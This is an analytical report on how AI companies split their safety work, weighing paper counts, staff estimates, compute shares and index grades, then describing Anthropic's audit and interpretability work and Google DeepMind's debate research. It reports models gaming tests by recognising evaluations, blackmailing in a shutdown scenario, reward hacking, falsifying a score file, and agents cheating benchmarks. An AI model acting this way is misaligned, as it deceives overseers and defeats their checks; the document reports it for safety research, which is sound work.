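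The team stayed together and looked for problems that suited its skills. It said it did not particularly care whether people still called the work interpretability. An outsider could easily see this as a department looking for something to do. In a comment on the announcement, a long-standing critic complained that the approach had dominated for years partly because the safety community was in awe of Olah.

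But the skills did turn out to be useful. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives an example from Anthropic, whose Claude Sonnet 4.5 model showed no misalignment on the company's existing tests. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. When interpretability researchers found the pattern of activations linked to this recognition and subtracted it, the model showed misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time. So habit may keep a team going until a good use for its skills appears. Habit also doesn't explain everything at Google DeepMind, because the team chose its new problems partly for their importance in preparing for artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

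If people and habit decide the mix, a company's mix of safety work should change when important researchers join or leave, even if the evidence about threats stays the same. Companies that fear the same threats but have different founders should also differ in the work they do. And when a company's leaders change their minds about a threat, the mix should take years to catch up, because retraining a department takes much longer than rewriting a framework.

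### What a company is well placed to do

A company has a comparative advantage in the work where its lead over others is greatest. Suppose it is twice as good as a university at interpretability, but ten times as good at testing the newest models, because only its own staff can use them before release. The two will get the most done if the company concentrates on testing and leaves interpretability to the university, even though the company is better at both.

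Companies that train frontier models have the models themselves, a lot of computing power and detailed records of how people use their products. Delaney and colleagues add that these companies are well placed to use AI in their safety research, since they often have more advanced models than the public does. A company that runs social networks already has moderators, written rules for difficult cases and many labelled examples of abuse. An extra million dollars may therefore achieve more there in content safety than in a new alignment team, even if the company's leaders think misalignment is the greater danger.

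This explanation does not fit Anthropic's interpretability work very well. Delaney and colleagues think that academia may be especially well suited to this field because researchers can improve the methods on smaller models, and Amodei says that many parts of it do not need huge computing resources. If every organisation did what it was relatively best at, Anthropic would leave much of this basic research to universities. But some interpretability work needs the newest models. No university could have examined Sonnet 4.5 before its release without Anthropic's help. A company that followed its comparative advantage would concentrate on inspecting its own unreleased models.

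Comparative advantage also doesn't explain what companies publish about harms in use. Their records of real conversations give them an enormous lead over outsiders, so they should dominate this research. Strauss and colleagues found that companies publish little of it, either because they would rather not know about the harms or because they keep their findings private.

If this explanation is right, a company's mix of safety work should change when it gains a new asset or when others gain access to one that only it had. A company with a large moderation staff should put more of its safety work into content safety, but this effect should weaken once good filters are cheap for everyone.

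### Two threat models with the same mix

An invented example shows how easily we can misread a portfolio. Suppose that two companies work on only two threats, misalignment and misuse, and that they consider both equally harmful. Each divides its effort in proportion to the risk it perceives multiplied by its productivity, which is how much protection it gets from a given amount of work:

alignment effort ÷ misuse effort = (misalignment risk × alignment productivity) ÷ (misuse risk × misuse productivity)

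Company A puts the risk of misalignment at 20% and the risk of misuse at 10%, and it is equally productive at both kinds of work. Company B's estimates are the reverse, but it is four times as productive at alignment work as at misuse work.

| | Misalignment risk | Misuse risk | Alignment productivity | Misuse productivity | Alignment effort to misuse effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 20% | 10% | 1 | 1 | 20 to 10, or 2 to 1 |
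| Company B | 10% | 20% | 4 | 1 | 40 to 20, or 2 to 1 |

Both companies devote two thirds of their effort to alignment, even though misalignment is not what Company B fears most. An outsider therefore can't infer a company's threat model from its mix of safety work alone.

The rule has some basis, because it gives the best division if every doubling of effort on a threat brings the same extra benefit, and that benefit is larger for greater risks and more productive teams. A different rule would change the numbers, but as long as both risk and productivity matter, different combinations of them can lead to the same split. Even more combinations would fit if we included the other explanations, for example by adding a third factor for how much each kind of work helps sales.

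Economists face the same difficulty when they study people's choices. Manski (2004) points out in *Measuring Expectations* that the same choices can fit many combinations of what people want and what they expect. He recommends asking people directly for their probabilities. Honest answers would let us tell Company A from Company B.

Without such figures, even changes over time may tell us little. Suppose new evidence makes both companies double their estimate of misuse risk. Company A's split becomes 20 to 20, and Company B's becomes 40 to 40, so both now divide their effort equally. Their reaction shows that perceived risk affects what they do, but we still cannot tell which threat either company feared more. It would be more revealing if Company B instead lost its special skill at alignment, perhaps because its best researchers left. If it were then equally productive at both kinds of work,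 its split would fall to 1 to 2, while Company A's stayed at 2 to 1.

### The beliefs behind the skills

Someone who favours the threat-model view could reply that Company B may owe its skill to founders who feared misalignment, hired people to work on it and spent years training them. If so, people and comparative advantage are partly the result of an earlier threat model.

Anthropic fits this reply quite well. Although Amodei mentions a commercial advantage, his main reason for studying the inside of models is that they might learn to deceive people or seek power. He argues that outward behaviour is poor evidence of this, since a deceptive model would try to behave well. Delaney and colleagues note that reducing large-scale risks from AI was an important motive in the founding of Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. They left this motive out of their analysis because its effect on the choice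 between kinds of research was unclear, and because companies may care more about profit as the sums involved grow.

But the reply cannot explain why interpretability became so prominent at Anthropic in particular, because all three companies began with similar worries. Olah's earlier career explains that better. The reply is also weak for assets that come from another business. Meta employs moderators because it runs social networks, and would need them even if it had never trained a language model.

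The influence can also run the other way. People who have spent ten years learning to look inside AI models have a reason to believe in dangers that only such work could detect, and they may prefer employers who share that belief. Amodei's essay cannot show whether the belief or the expertise came first at Anthropic, because he wrote it about four years after the company began its interpretability research.

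## What papers, staff lists and spending figures show

Public counts of papers, staff and spending may badly misstate how companies divide their safety work, though they are the easiest way to compare companies. Companies keep some of their safety research private. Anthropic says that people in all its key teams work on safety, so a count of job titles containing "safety" would miss many of them.

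Publications can misrepresent the mix of a company's research because some kinds are easier to publish than others. Secrecy would not distort the mix if the company published the same share of each kind. Delaney and colleagues point out that interpretability research is fairly harmless to publish, while a paper on robustness, a model's ability to withstand unusual inputs and deliberate attacks, may help attackers beat the defences. If a company finished 40 projects in each field and published 30 on interpretability but only 10 on robustness, its publications would make interpretability look three times as large as robustness, although the company did equal amounts of both.

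Publication counts can also understate safety research. Some of it makes models more capable, so a company may want to hide it from competitors or foreign governments. This probably affects training on human feedback the most. Other research stays unpublished only because nobody wants to write it up. We can't correct the counts by adding to the more secretive fields, because we don't know how much research in each field goes unpublished.

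### Eighty papers from three companies

Delaney and colleagues collected safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI released between January 2022 and July 2024. They counted a paper if it appeared on a company's website or if its first author listed that company as an affiliation. Many papers fitted several categories, so the researchers put each one in the closest match and used a language model to check their choices.

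The first version of their review, from September 2024, had 61 papers. A corrected version has 80.

| Category | First version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 21 (34%) | 31 (39%) |
| Interpretability | 17 (28%) | 19 (24%) |
| Robustness | 8 (13%) | 10 (13%) |
| Safety evaluations | 7 (11%) | 9 (11%) |
| All other categories | 8 (13%) | 11 (14%) |
| Total | 61 | 80 |

The correction raised the total by almost a third, and more than half of the increase was in human feedback. Interpretability gained two papers, but its share of the total fell slightly, from 28% to 24%. The order of the four main categories stayed the same.

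Changing a definition makes more difference. Training on human feedback also improves the product, so someone could reasonably count it as product work. Excluding those 31 papers leaves 49 and raises interpretability's share from 24% to 39%. The best figure is probably somewhere in between, because the human feedback category also includes debate and other long-term research.

The clearest figure for an individual company is Anthropic's share of interpretability papers. Delaney and colleagues credit Anthropic with 12 of the 17 papers in their first version. Their corrected version still has "12 out of the 17", although the category now has 19 papers. If the correction only added papers, Anthropic wrote between 12 and 14 of the 19, or roughly two thirds to three quarters.

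This is good evidence that Anthropic led the published research on interpretability, but weaker evidence of how the company divided its own safety work, which also depends on how much else it did. Twelve interpretability papers would be 80% of a company's safety papers if it published 15 in total, but 30% if it published 40.

The 80 papers also cover only part of a safety portfolio. Delaney and colleagues excluded research on preventing the theft of models and on reducing the risks of systems already in use. They mention a large body of work that tests models for hate speech, stereotypes and privacy violations, but they count only evaluations for large-scale risks. The table therefore omits security and most of trust and safety, and would not reflect a change in a company's spending on either.

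### A wider sample that includes Meta

Strauss and colleagues used a much broader definition of safety research. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at six American universities and five companies: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. They used o3-mini, an OpenAI language model, to help pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 of them from companies, and sort these into eight categories.

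The sorting relied on titles and abstracts, and 92 abstracts were missing. A language model can sort thousands of papers, far more than a small team could read, but it can also repeat the same mistake across all of them. In machine translation, for example, "alignment" means matching the words of two languages. If a model misreads such a term, a larger sample will not correct the error.

Strauss and colleagues split credit for joint papers by authorship, so if two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, the company gets half a paper. This reduced the sample by about two fifths. Under Delaney and colleagues' rule, OpenAI would get a whole paper if the first author worked there, and nothing if the first author was a university researcher, unless the paper was on OpenAI's website. Both rules are defensible, but a company that often supervises outside researchers will look more productive under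 Strauss and colleagues' rule than under Delaney and colleagues'.

They found that companies were increasingly concentrating on alignment and on testing and evaluation, and that only universities still paid attention to ethics and bias. Their figure of 4% for corporate papers on high-risk uses and harms came from keyword searches of titles and abstracts, and is not a reliable measure of trust and safety's share. The topics include copyright and coding errors, which most companies would give to other departments, and the searches could easily miss a paper that describes a relevant harm in different words.

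The corporate results are also weak evidence about Anthropic and OpenAI. After the adjustment for authorship, Anthropic had 62 papers on any aspect of generative AI and OpenAI had 64, together about 8% of the five companies' 1,527. Their share of the safety papers may well be higher, but a corporate average could still mostly reflect Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta. Both companies' safety papers have far more citations than those of any university in the sample, but citations measure influence rather than the work put into a paper, and an influential paper may have taken two people a month.

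Meta probably did more safety research than the sample shows. Strauss and colleagues collected papers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites but not from Meta's, and they acknowledge that this likely understates corporate research. They found Meta's papers through OpenAlex, an open database of research, and kept only those whose title or abstract included terms such as "language model", "transformer" or "generative model". A paper on finding networks of fake accounts or recognising violent pictures might include none of these terms, but we would need to count such papers to find out whether Meta favours content integrity.

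### A count that runs to 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) includes a more recent count of safety research. It builds on a list by Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked AI companies' safety practices on his website AI Lab Watch. His list ended in July 2025, and the institute extended it to the end of May 2026.

| Year | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
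| 2023 | 7 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| 2024 | 11 | 11 | 12 | 5 |
| 2025 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| January to May 2026 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 46 | 40 | 28 | 9 |

Anthropic produced 37% of the four companies' total, Google DeepMind 33%, OpenAI 23% and Meta 7%. The institute found no qualifying work from xAI. Anthropic's lead is recent, since Google DeepMind published almost twice as much as Anthropic in 2023.

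These figures support half of the common claim, because Anthropic and Google DeepMind do publish more research of this kind than Meta, even though Meta is far larger than Anthropic. But the list includes only work that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misalignment or misuse, such as interpretability, tests for dangerous capabilities and the removal of hazardous knowledge from models. A Meta paper on bullying would not qualify, so the count does not show whether Meta favours content integrity or publishes little safety research of any kind.

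The list has 18 Anthropic publications for 2023 and 2024 together. Delaney and colleagues found at least 12 Anthropic papers on interpretability between January 2022 and July 2024, so interpretability was probably a large part of what the company published in those years. The periods and definitions differ too much to calculate an exact share.

Meta had three publications on the list in the first five months of 2026, compared with one in all of 2025 and five in 2024. Its alignment research may be growing now that its framework has a section on loss of control, but three publications are too few to tell, especially as different people compiled the earlier and later parts of the list.

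Such a count also depends on where companies publish. OpenAI says in its answers to the institute's survey that it started an Alignment Blog in December 2025 to share research in progress. Anthropic has a separate website for its alignment research. The institute's list is almost entirely papers, so it may miss work that appears only as a post. If researchers move from papers to posts, their company will seem to do less safety research even if they do just as much.

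Dividing each company's safety papers by its total papers would not help much. Companies keep much of their work on improving language models secret, and Google DeepMind publishes a lot of research on biology and other sciences, which could by itself give it a low safety share.

### Who works on safety

Counting staff should avoid some of these problems, because it includes engineers who never publish. In March 2026 the Indian newspaper Mint carried a Bloomberg Opinion column with an estimate of how many people work full time on making AI safe. The companies declined to give the columnist figures, so she asked the London firm Glass.ai to investigate. It searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources.

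Glass.ai identified 373 people working on safety at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees (a little over 3%). It placed 119 of them, almost a third, at Anthropic. It defined safety work broadly, and counted people with generic titles such as "member of technical staff", temporary research fellows and participants in bug bounty programmes, who are usually not employees.

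Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all said the estimates were too low but again declined to give their own. Anthropic said safety was "not siloed into one function" and that the estimate of 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose main job is reducing risks from advanced AI. xAI did not reply.

Anthropic's objection is plausible, and it affects estimates of the mix of safety work as well as the total. Interpretability usually needs a specialised team, while training a model to refuse dangerous requests or protecting the computers it runs on is easier to spread across a company. A search for safety specialists will therefore tend to find the interpretability researchers and miss some of the engineers. Security staff may be even harder to find if they keep their online profiles vague. But a company's claim that everyone works on safety is almost impossible to check, and the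 company could settle the matter by publishing numbers.

Glass.ai's estimate does not separate people who align models with human values, people who keep systems secure and people who try to stop chatbots from driving users into psychosis. The 119 people counted at Anthropic could be mostly alignment researchers or mostly safeguards engineers. The estimate also leaves out Meta, so it cannot be used to test the common claim.

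The Future of Life Institute came closer to asking how companies divide their safety work. Its survey asked each company to list its technical safety teams, distinguish immediate product safety from fundamental research, and estimate the number of full-time technical staff on each team, counting each person only once. Honest answers would have shown much of this division.

Of the companies that answered, only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a headcount. It reported "10+" people in its Safety Center, which works on immediate product safety, such as classifiers and preventing jailbreaks. Anthropic named teams for alignment science, interpretability, safeguards and "frontier red team" work, and said it had others. OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects under two leaders, including two on interpretability and others on dangerous-capability evaluation, alignment evaluation and the control of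 models. Meta named one team for preparedness, red teaming and alignment, and another for AI security. Google DeepMind returned the survey, but the published answers include nothing from it on this question.

The lengths of these lists are a poor guide to how much safety work each company does, because a single large team can do more than eight small ones and companies divide their teams for many reasons. Meta put preparedness, red teaming and alignment into one team, while OpenAI listed alignment evaluation and dangerous-capability evaluation separately. The question was also about technical safety research, so the answers would leave out most of the moderators, clinicians and policy staff who work on everyday harms. The lists do show that companies other than Anthropic work on interpretability, and that Meta has people working on alignment.

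Even good staff numbers would need some care, because a few people can have a lot of influence. The column in Mint reports that one person was the main author of Claude's Constitution, but a staff count would treat that person the same as someone who handles routine alerts.

### Money and computing power

Spending would be the best common measure of safety work, since it covers researchers, moderators, computers and physical security. Anthropic's preparations for a stock market listing seemed likely to provide some figures, because a company must publish a prospectus describing its business, accounts and risks before it sells shares to the public.

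Reuters saw a draft Anthropic document for investors in September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, the draft did not disclose how much the company had spent on safety research. According to the draft, the returns on this spending were unclear, and safety research competes with model development for limited computing power, money and skilled researchers. About 80 of its 261 pages of main text dealt with risks, but these are legal disclosures and have little to do with how a company divides its safety work.

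According to an Anthropic blog post cited in the same article, safety received 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development in a sample week in July 2026. Safety's share was 12% for research and development driven by AI systems. If the wider total included this AI-driven work, safety received less than 6% of the rest.

This gives a rough upper limit on spending. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026), which draws on the public prospectus of 26 October, puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs at $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026. Six per cent of that is about $540 million. The bill also covers the computers that run Claude for customers, so if the sample week was typical, safety research must have used less than $540 million of computing in those six months, and possibly much less.

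Computing power is a poor guide to how a company divides its safety work. Training experiments can use thousands of chips, while a clinician who writes guidance on self-harm needs only a laptop. Running the classifiers that screen customers' conversations probably doesn't count as research and development. A company could put 6% of its research computing into safety and a far larger or smaller share of its staff. The 6% figure also doesn't separate alignment from misuse safeguards, and other companies' figures would be comparable only if they used the same definitions.

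Grants to outside researchers are much smaller, but they usually have a stated purpose. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent alignment research created by the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI also set aside $2 million for outside research on AI and mental health. A Google DeepMind fund distributes $5 million to $15 million a year, with priorities such as interpretability, dangerous-capability evaluation and the alignment of frontier models. The Future of Life Institute found no grant programme for outside safety research at Meta.

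OpenAI therefore promised almost four times as much in grants for alignment as for mental health. It may divide its own safety budget differently. Companies may prefer to pay outsiders for the research they are worst placed to do themselves, in which case larger grants would tend to go to areas where they do less work internally. Mental health research might also need less money per project. The grants do show that OpenAI was willing to pay for research on both.

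### Grades for conduct

The Future of Life Institute's index is the best-known comparison of AI companies' safety. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six domains. Seven independent experts then graded nine companies, though not every expert graded every domain. The table leaves out the three Chinese companies and the French company Mistral.

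| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |
| Overall | C+ | C | C | D+ | F |

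The difference between a company's grades in two rows is not a reliable sign of what it emphasises, because the experts grade each domain against a fixed standard. The standard for existential safety is very demanding, and an A requires a comprehensive plan with numerical safeguards against loss of control. A company could put most of its safety budget into that problem and still get a D if nobody knew how to solve it. Anthropic's higher grade for current harms than for existential safety therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it cares more about everyday harms than its reputation implies.

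The institute counted 46 research publications from Anthropic and 28 from OpenAI, yet both companies received a D+ for existential safety. Published research is one of four indicators in that domain. The others are a company's strategy, its monitoring of models in internal use and its support for outside researchers. Some of the experts also doubted that interpretability would prevent a catastrophe even if it detected the danger, so a company that doubled its interpretability team might not impress them.

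Many indicators have little to do with the amount of safety work. In the information sharing domain, companies gain credit for publishing the instructions they give their chatbots, signing voluntary commitments and returning the institute's survey. The governance domain covers legal structure and protection for whistleblowers. These may matter a great deal for safety, but a company could improve its grade in both domains without moving anyone between safety teams.

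Meta got a D- for current harms, the domain that seems most relevant to the claim about the company. This was not much better than its F for existential safety and well below Anthropic's B-. But the grade is limited evidence about everyday harms, because the indicators don't include Meta's moderation of Facebook and Instagram. The experts judged how models perform on safety benchmarks, whether developers mark AI-generated content and protect users' privacy, how they respond to serious incidents, and whether they supply the military. One expert objected that the domain was "not a fully representative assessment of current harm", and the institute agrees that harms such as chatbot-related psychosis and the loss of independent thinking are difficult to compare across companies.

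Security is even harder to judge from outside. The institute says it cannot assess how much companies invest in protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it. It also has to assume that official reports are truthful, and it often can't tell whether a company is doing little or just not disclosing what it does.

The table below sets out how far each measure can take us.

| Measure | What it can show | What it cannot show |
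|---|---|---|
| Delaney and colleagues: 80 papers, 2022 to mid-2024 | Which kinds of technical research three companies published, and Anthropic's lead in interpretability | Anything about Meta, security or most trust and safety work |
| Strauss and colleagues: 383 corporate papers, 2020 to March 2025 | Broad trends in five companies' published research, including the neglect of some harms in use | Unpublished product work, or the full extent of Meta's research |
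| Future of Life Institute: research count, 2023 to May 2026 | How much research on large-scale risks each company published | Content integrity, or the effort behind each publication |
| Glass.ai estimate in Mint, March 2026 | The rough number of people at four companies whose safety work is visible online | How those people divide among kinds of safety work |
| Anthropic's computing shares in The Indian Express, July 2026 | Safety's share of research computing in one week at one company | Staff, safeguards in daily use, or the split within safety |
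| Grants to outside researchers | Which subjects a company will pay others to study | How it divides its own safety budget |
| Future of Life Institute: grades, Summer 2026 | How experts judge a company's conduct on the public evidence | The share of effort that goes to each kind of safety work |

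## Alignment and interpretability at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both do a good deal of alignment research, but the common claim that they favour *long-term* alignment is doubtful. Some researchers study problems that no present model poses, such as how to judge the work of an AI system that is better than any person at the task. Others study present models, hoping that the lessons will apply to later ones, and their work may also improve current products. Both companies report doing plenty of each kind of research, and a growing part of Google DeepMind's work concerns existing models.

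### Anthropic's bumpers

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* sets out a strategy for aligning AI systems that match human experts in at least some important fields. The name refers to the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. The strategy is based on the idea that a company that can't be sure of training an aligned model may still be able to notice and correct a misaligned one in time.

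Staff would start with a model that has learned to predict text and train it to be helpful, harmless and honest. At several points they would audit it with many methods at once. If they found signs of misalignment, they would look for the rough cause, perhaps a badly designed reward or a batch of mislabelled data. They would then return to an earlier point in training, change what seemed responsible and try again. They would release the model only once they stopped finding problems in the audits, and would keep monitoring it afterwards. If the same failures kept coming back, they would change plans.

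Anthropic reports that partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 exploited loopholes in coding tasks to earn reward without doing the work, a fault known as reward hacking. Anthropic partly fixed this by changing the training.

The strategy favours a broad mix of research because no single check is reliable, and several checks help only if they fail for different reasons. If each check missed a dangerous model half the time, independently of the others, two checks would both miss it one time in four, and six would all miss it one time in 64. The difference matters more if the company has to retrain repeatedly. If ten attempts in a row produced a dangerous model, the chance that at least one would pass every check would be 94% with two checks and 15% with six.

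These numbers are only illustrative, and real checks are never fully independent. Six tests that all rely on the model's written answers could all miss a model that writes what its examiners hope to read. So the company needs different people to study activations, test behaviour, monitor the model in use, and build misaligned models to try out the checks. Anthropic says this reasoning had already motivated major parts of its safety research, and that it was hiring for several teams, two of them new, to carry out this work.

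Anthropic's strategy is fairly short-term. The company thought that AI might automate much of AI research within a couple of years, and that a proper theory of alignment was unlikely to arrive in time. It therefore largely gave up on confident, principled arguments for a model's safety. It also expects the strategy to start failing once systems reason much better than people, because such systems might find ways past the checks that no human tester had thought of. It hopes that by then AI systems of roughly human ability will be doing much of the safety research.

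### Reading what a model does not write

Anthropic's interpretability team provides some of these checks. Its paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a way to find concepts that a model is using but has not put into words. Anthropic explains the method in a July 2026 summary, *A global workspace in language models*.

The method is called the Jacobian lens, after a tool in calculus that records how strongly each output of a system responds to a small change in each input. For every word in Claude's vocabulary, the lens finds the pattern of activations that makes Claude more likely to use that word later. The researchers then check which of these patterns are active while Claude processes a text, and get a readable list of the corresponding words.

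To test whether the patterns affect Claude's answers, the researchers changed them. They asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appeared in neither the question nor the answer, but its pattern became active partway through the calculation. When they replaced it with the pattern for "ant", Claude answered six instead of eight. In another test they swapped "France" for "China", and Claude's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency changed to match. Several parts of the network must therefore have been using the same pattern.

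These patterns account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed them, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. Anthropic compares them to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe the brain uses to share information among its specialised parts.

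The most useful result for safety comes from a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, finds evidence that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. Sonnet 4.5 never blackmails him in this test, though some earlier models did. But the lens showed the patterns for "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When the researchers switched off these and similar patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Its good behaviour may have depended partly on recognising the test, as it did in its pre-release audit.

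The lens has also helped explain behaviour from an audit Anthropic carried out before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. When the model was asked to improve a system's performance score, it edited the score file instead. The pattern for "manipulation" became active as the model wrote the false figures.

The lens is approximate and can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, a short piece of text that a model handles as one unit. Finding no suspicious words is therefore weak evidence that a model is honest. The basic findings have some outside support, since Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reproduced some of them on a model whose weights are public.

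### Auditing the auditors

Anthropic set a target of making its alignment assessments systematic by 1 October 2026, and promised to publish the findings in its Risk Reports or the system cards that accompany new models. The assessments use both interpretability and behavioural testing, which can be partly automated with the open-source tool Petri. In Petri, one model invents a scenario and converses with the model under test, and a judge model then scores the transcript.

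An audit may find no problems because the audit itself is bad. *Putting up Bumpers* therefore proposes giving a group of researchers full knowledge of the checks and asking them to build a misaligned model that passes them all. If they succeed, the checks are inadequate, but if they fail, the company learns less, because a model can be misaligned in many ways and the researchers will have tried only a few. In an earlier trial, Anthropic found that several independent methods, including prompting the model to speak as somebody other than the assistant, could reveal facts about a model's alignment that ordinary tests did not easily show.

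### Claude as an alignment researcher

Anthropic is also trying to automate the research itself. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* on whether AI agents could find ways to train ten common faults out of models. The faults included deception, flattery, reward hacking, hallucination and giving in to jailbreaks.

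For each fault, four agents surveyed the existing research. Five more, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote a short paper explaining it before seeing any results, and trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the model, and the agents shared their results on a forum. Another copy of Opus 4.8 read the code and rejected methods that trained on test questions or copied a stronger model's answers.

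The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved on each benchmark:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

A model that improves from 40% to 70% closes half of its 60-point gap to a perfect score. For each fault, Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on three to five benchmarks, which favors methods that improve all of them. A method that closes 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 20% on another scores 40%, but it would score zero if it made no progress on the second.

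The agents made progress on all ten faults. Their top-ranked methods beat the untrained model on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers.

The agents were compared with 28 researchers, each with at least a year's experience in AI safety and a paper on the relevant fault. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop a method and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison was not quite fair, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so probably included some luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems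 and conclude only that agents can supply promising methods for people to refine, at about $4 an hour compared with the $150 they paid the researchers. Perhaps more surprisingly, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

The fixes may also have made the models worse at following instructions. Scores for this fell for all ten faults, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. These methods passed the study's test for lost ability because its samples were too small to distinguish falls of that size from chance. A monitor also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly cases where the agent had rerun the same model to get a lucky score. None of the 39 was included in the reported results.

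In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, the early Opus 4.8 reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, Sonnet 5 designed the data to score well on a Petri audit, and the final score also came from a Petri audit, so the early Opus 4.8 might do worse on a different kind of test.

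This study shows how hard it is to separate long-term research from product work. It aimed to learn whether AI systems can help align their successors, but a model that flatters less and invents fewer facts would also benefit customers today. Earlier in 2026, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) presented an agent that repairs faults such as flattery and political bias with little human help. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave their agents a more clearly long-term problem, training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

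All of this works best when the agents can use a benchmark to check whether they have succeeded. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise, and there is no benchmark for some of the most worrying faults.

### Amplified oversight

Google DeepMind has a team working on that harder case, in which people cannot tell whether a model's answer is good. Shah and colleagues compare it to a person trying to judge a move by AlphaGo, the company's Go-playing program. Amplified oversight aims to give the model feedback as good as a person could give if they understood all the reasons behind its answer and had unlimited time to reflect, mainly by having AI systems help find those reasons.

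Debate is the best-known version. Suppose that a model has written a long program and claims that it is safe to install:

1. A second copy of the model looks for a flaw and points to one function that seems to send passwords to an outside server.
2. The first copy defends the function, and the two argue until they disagree about something small, such as what a single line does.
3. A human judge checks that line, which is much easier than checking the whole program.
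4. Training rewards the copy that the judge believes, so each copy learns to expose the other's errors and to avoid making errors that the other could expose.
5. Researchers then work out which other tasks need this kind of supervision, so that the model also behaves well in situations its training did not cover.

Debate can fail if a dishonest model breaks an easy question into many hard ones. Its opponent may know that the argument is wrong somewhere but be unable to find the mistake. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes a partial solution called prover-estimator debate, in which the opponent gives a probability for each claim instead of choosing one to attack. In a simplified case where an argument needs 100 independent claims to be true, an opponent who thought each was 99% likely would give the whole argument only a 37% chance. The dishonest model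 must then say which of those probabilities is wrong, and it can't, because it doesn't know where the flaw is either.

Human judgment is another weak point. In one study, the team found that human fact-checkers did much better when an AI system gave them evidence. When it also gave its reasoning and confidence, they could trust it too much and become less accurate.

The team also studies MONA, a training method for cases in which even a well-supported judge would not detect a model's trick. MONA trains the model to maximize only the approval it gets for its next step, and the overseer approves steps that seem likely to be useful later. Training therefore doesn't reward schemes that unfold over many steps, but the model can still carry out long plans whose value the overseer understands.

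The amplified oversight team puts most of its effort into experiments on debate. It has not yet published them, so a count of papers would miss most of the team's work.

### Google DeepMind's move towards Gemini

The amplified oversight team belongs to the AGI Safety and Alignment Team, the main group at Google DeepMind that works directly on technical approaches to existential risk from AI. Rohin Shah leads it. Other parts of the group work on monitoring and control, interpretability, alignment evaluations, the training of Gemini and the theory of how to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. The group also helps run the Frontier Safety Framework, though many other teams across Google now share that work.

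For years the group avoided Gemini's day-to-day safety problems, because they took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. According to Shah and Farquhar, it recently changed course and created a team called Deep Alignment, which works with Gemini's developers to get alignment methods into the released models. The group now expects the AI systems that first greatly speed up AI research to be fairly similar to today's, so progress on Gemini has a good chance of carrying over to them. If such systems arrive soon, they may be the next few versions of Gemini.

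A different team, Gemini Safety, is responsible for the safety and fairness of Google DeepMind's latest models, according to the company's 2026 job advertisement *Research Scientist, Gemini Safety*. Its staff train the models, test them for gaps and make them harder to abuse. The Gemini app, Google's cloud service and Search all use the results. Another Google DeepMind advertisement says that Gemini Safety includes a team that builds defences against severe risks. The alignment group is therefore a research partner to a product safety team. Google's *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind*, from June 2026, asks for someone to help turn the alignment group's research into practical training.

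In a December 2025 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, Shah said that getting safety work implemented amid the competing demands of an AI company was a bigger challenge than the research. A change to Gemini has to satisfy hundreds of constraints, and it can have unpredictable effects on other parts of the model.

Since announcing a change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team has helped build probes into Gemini's safeguards against misuse. It also investigates suspicious behaviour to find out whether the model meant harm. In one case, a model seemed to be protecting itself from shutdown, but ambiguous instructions had caused the behaviour.

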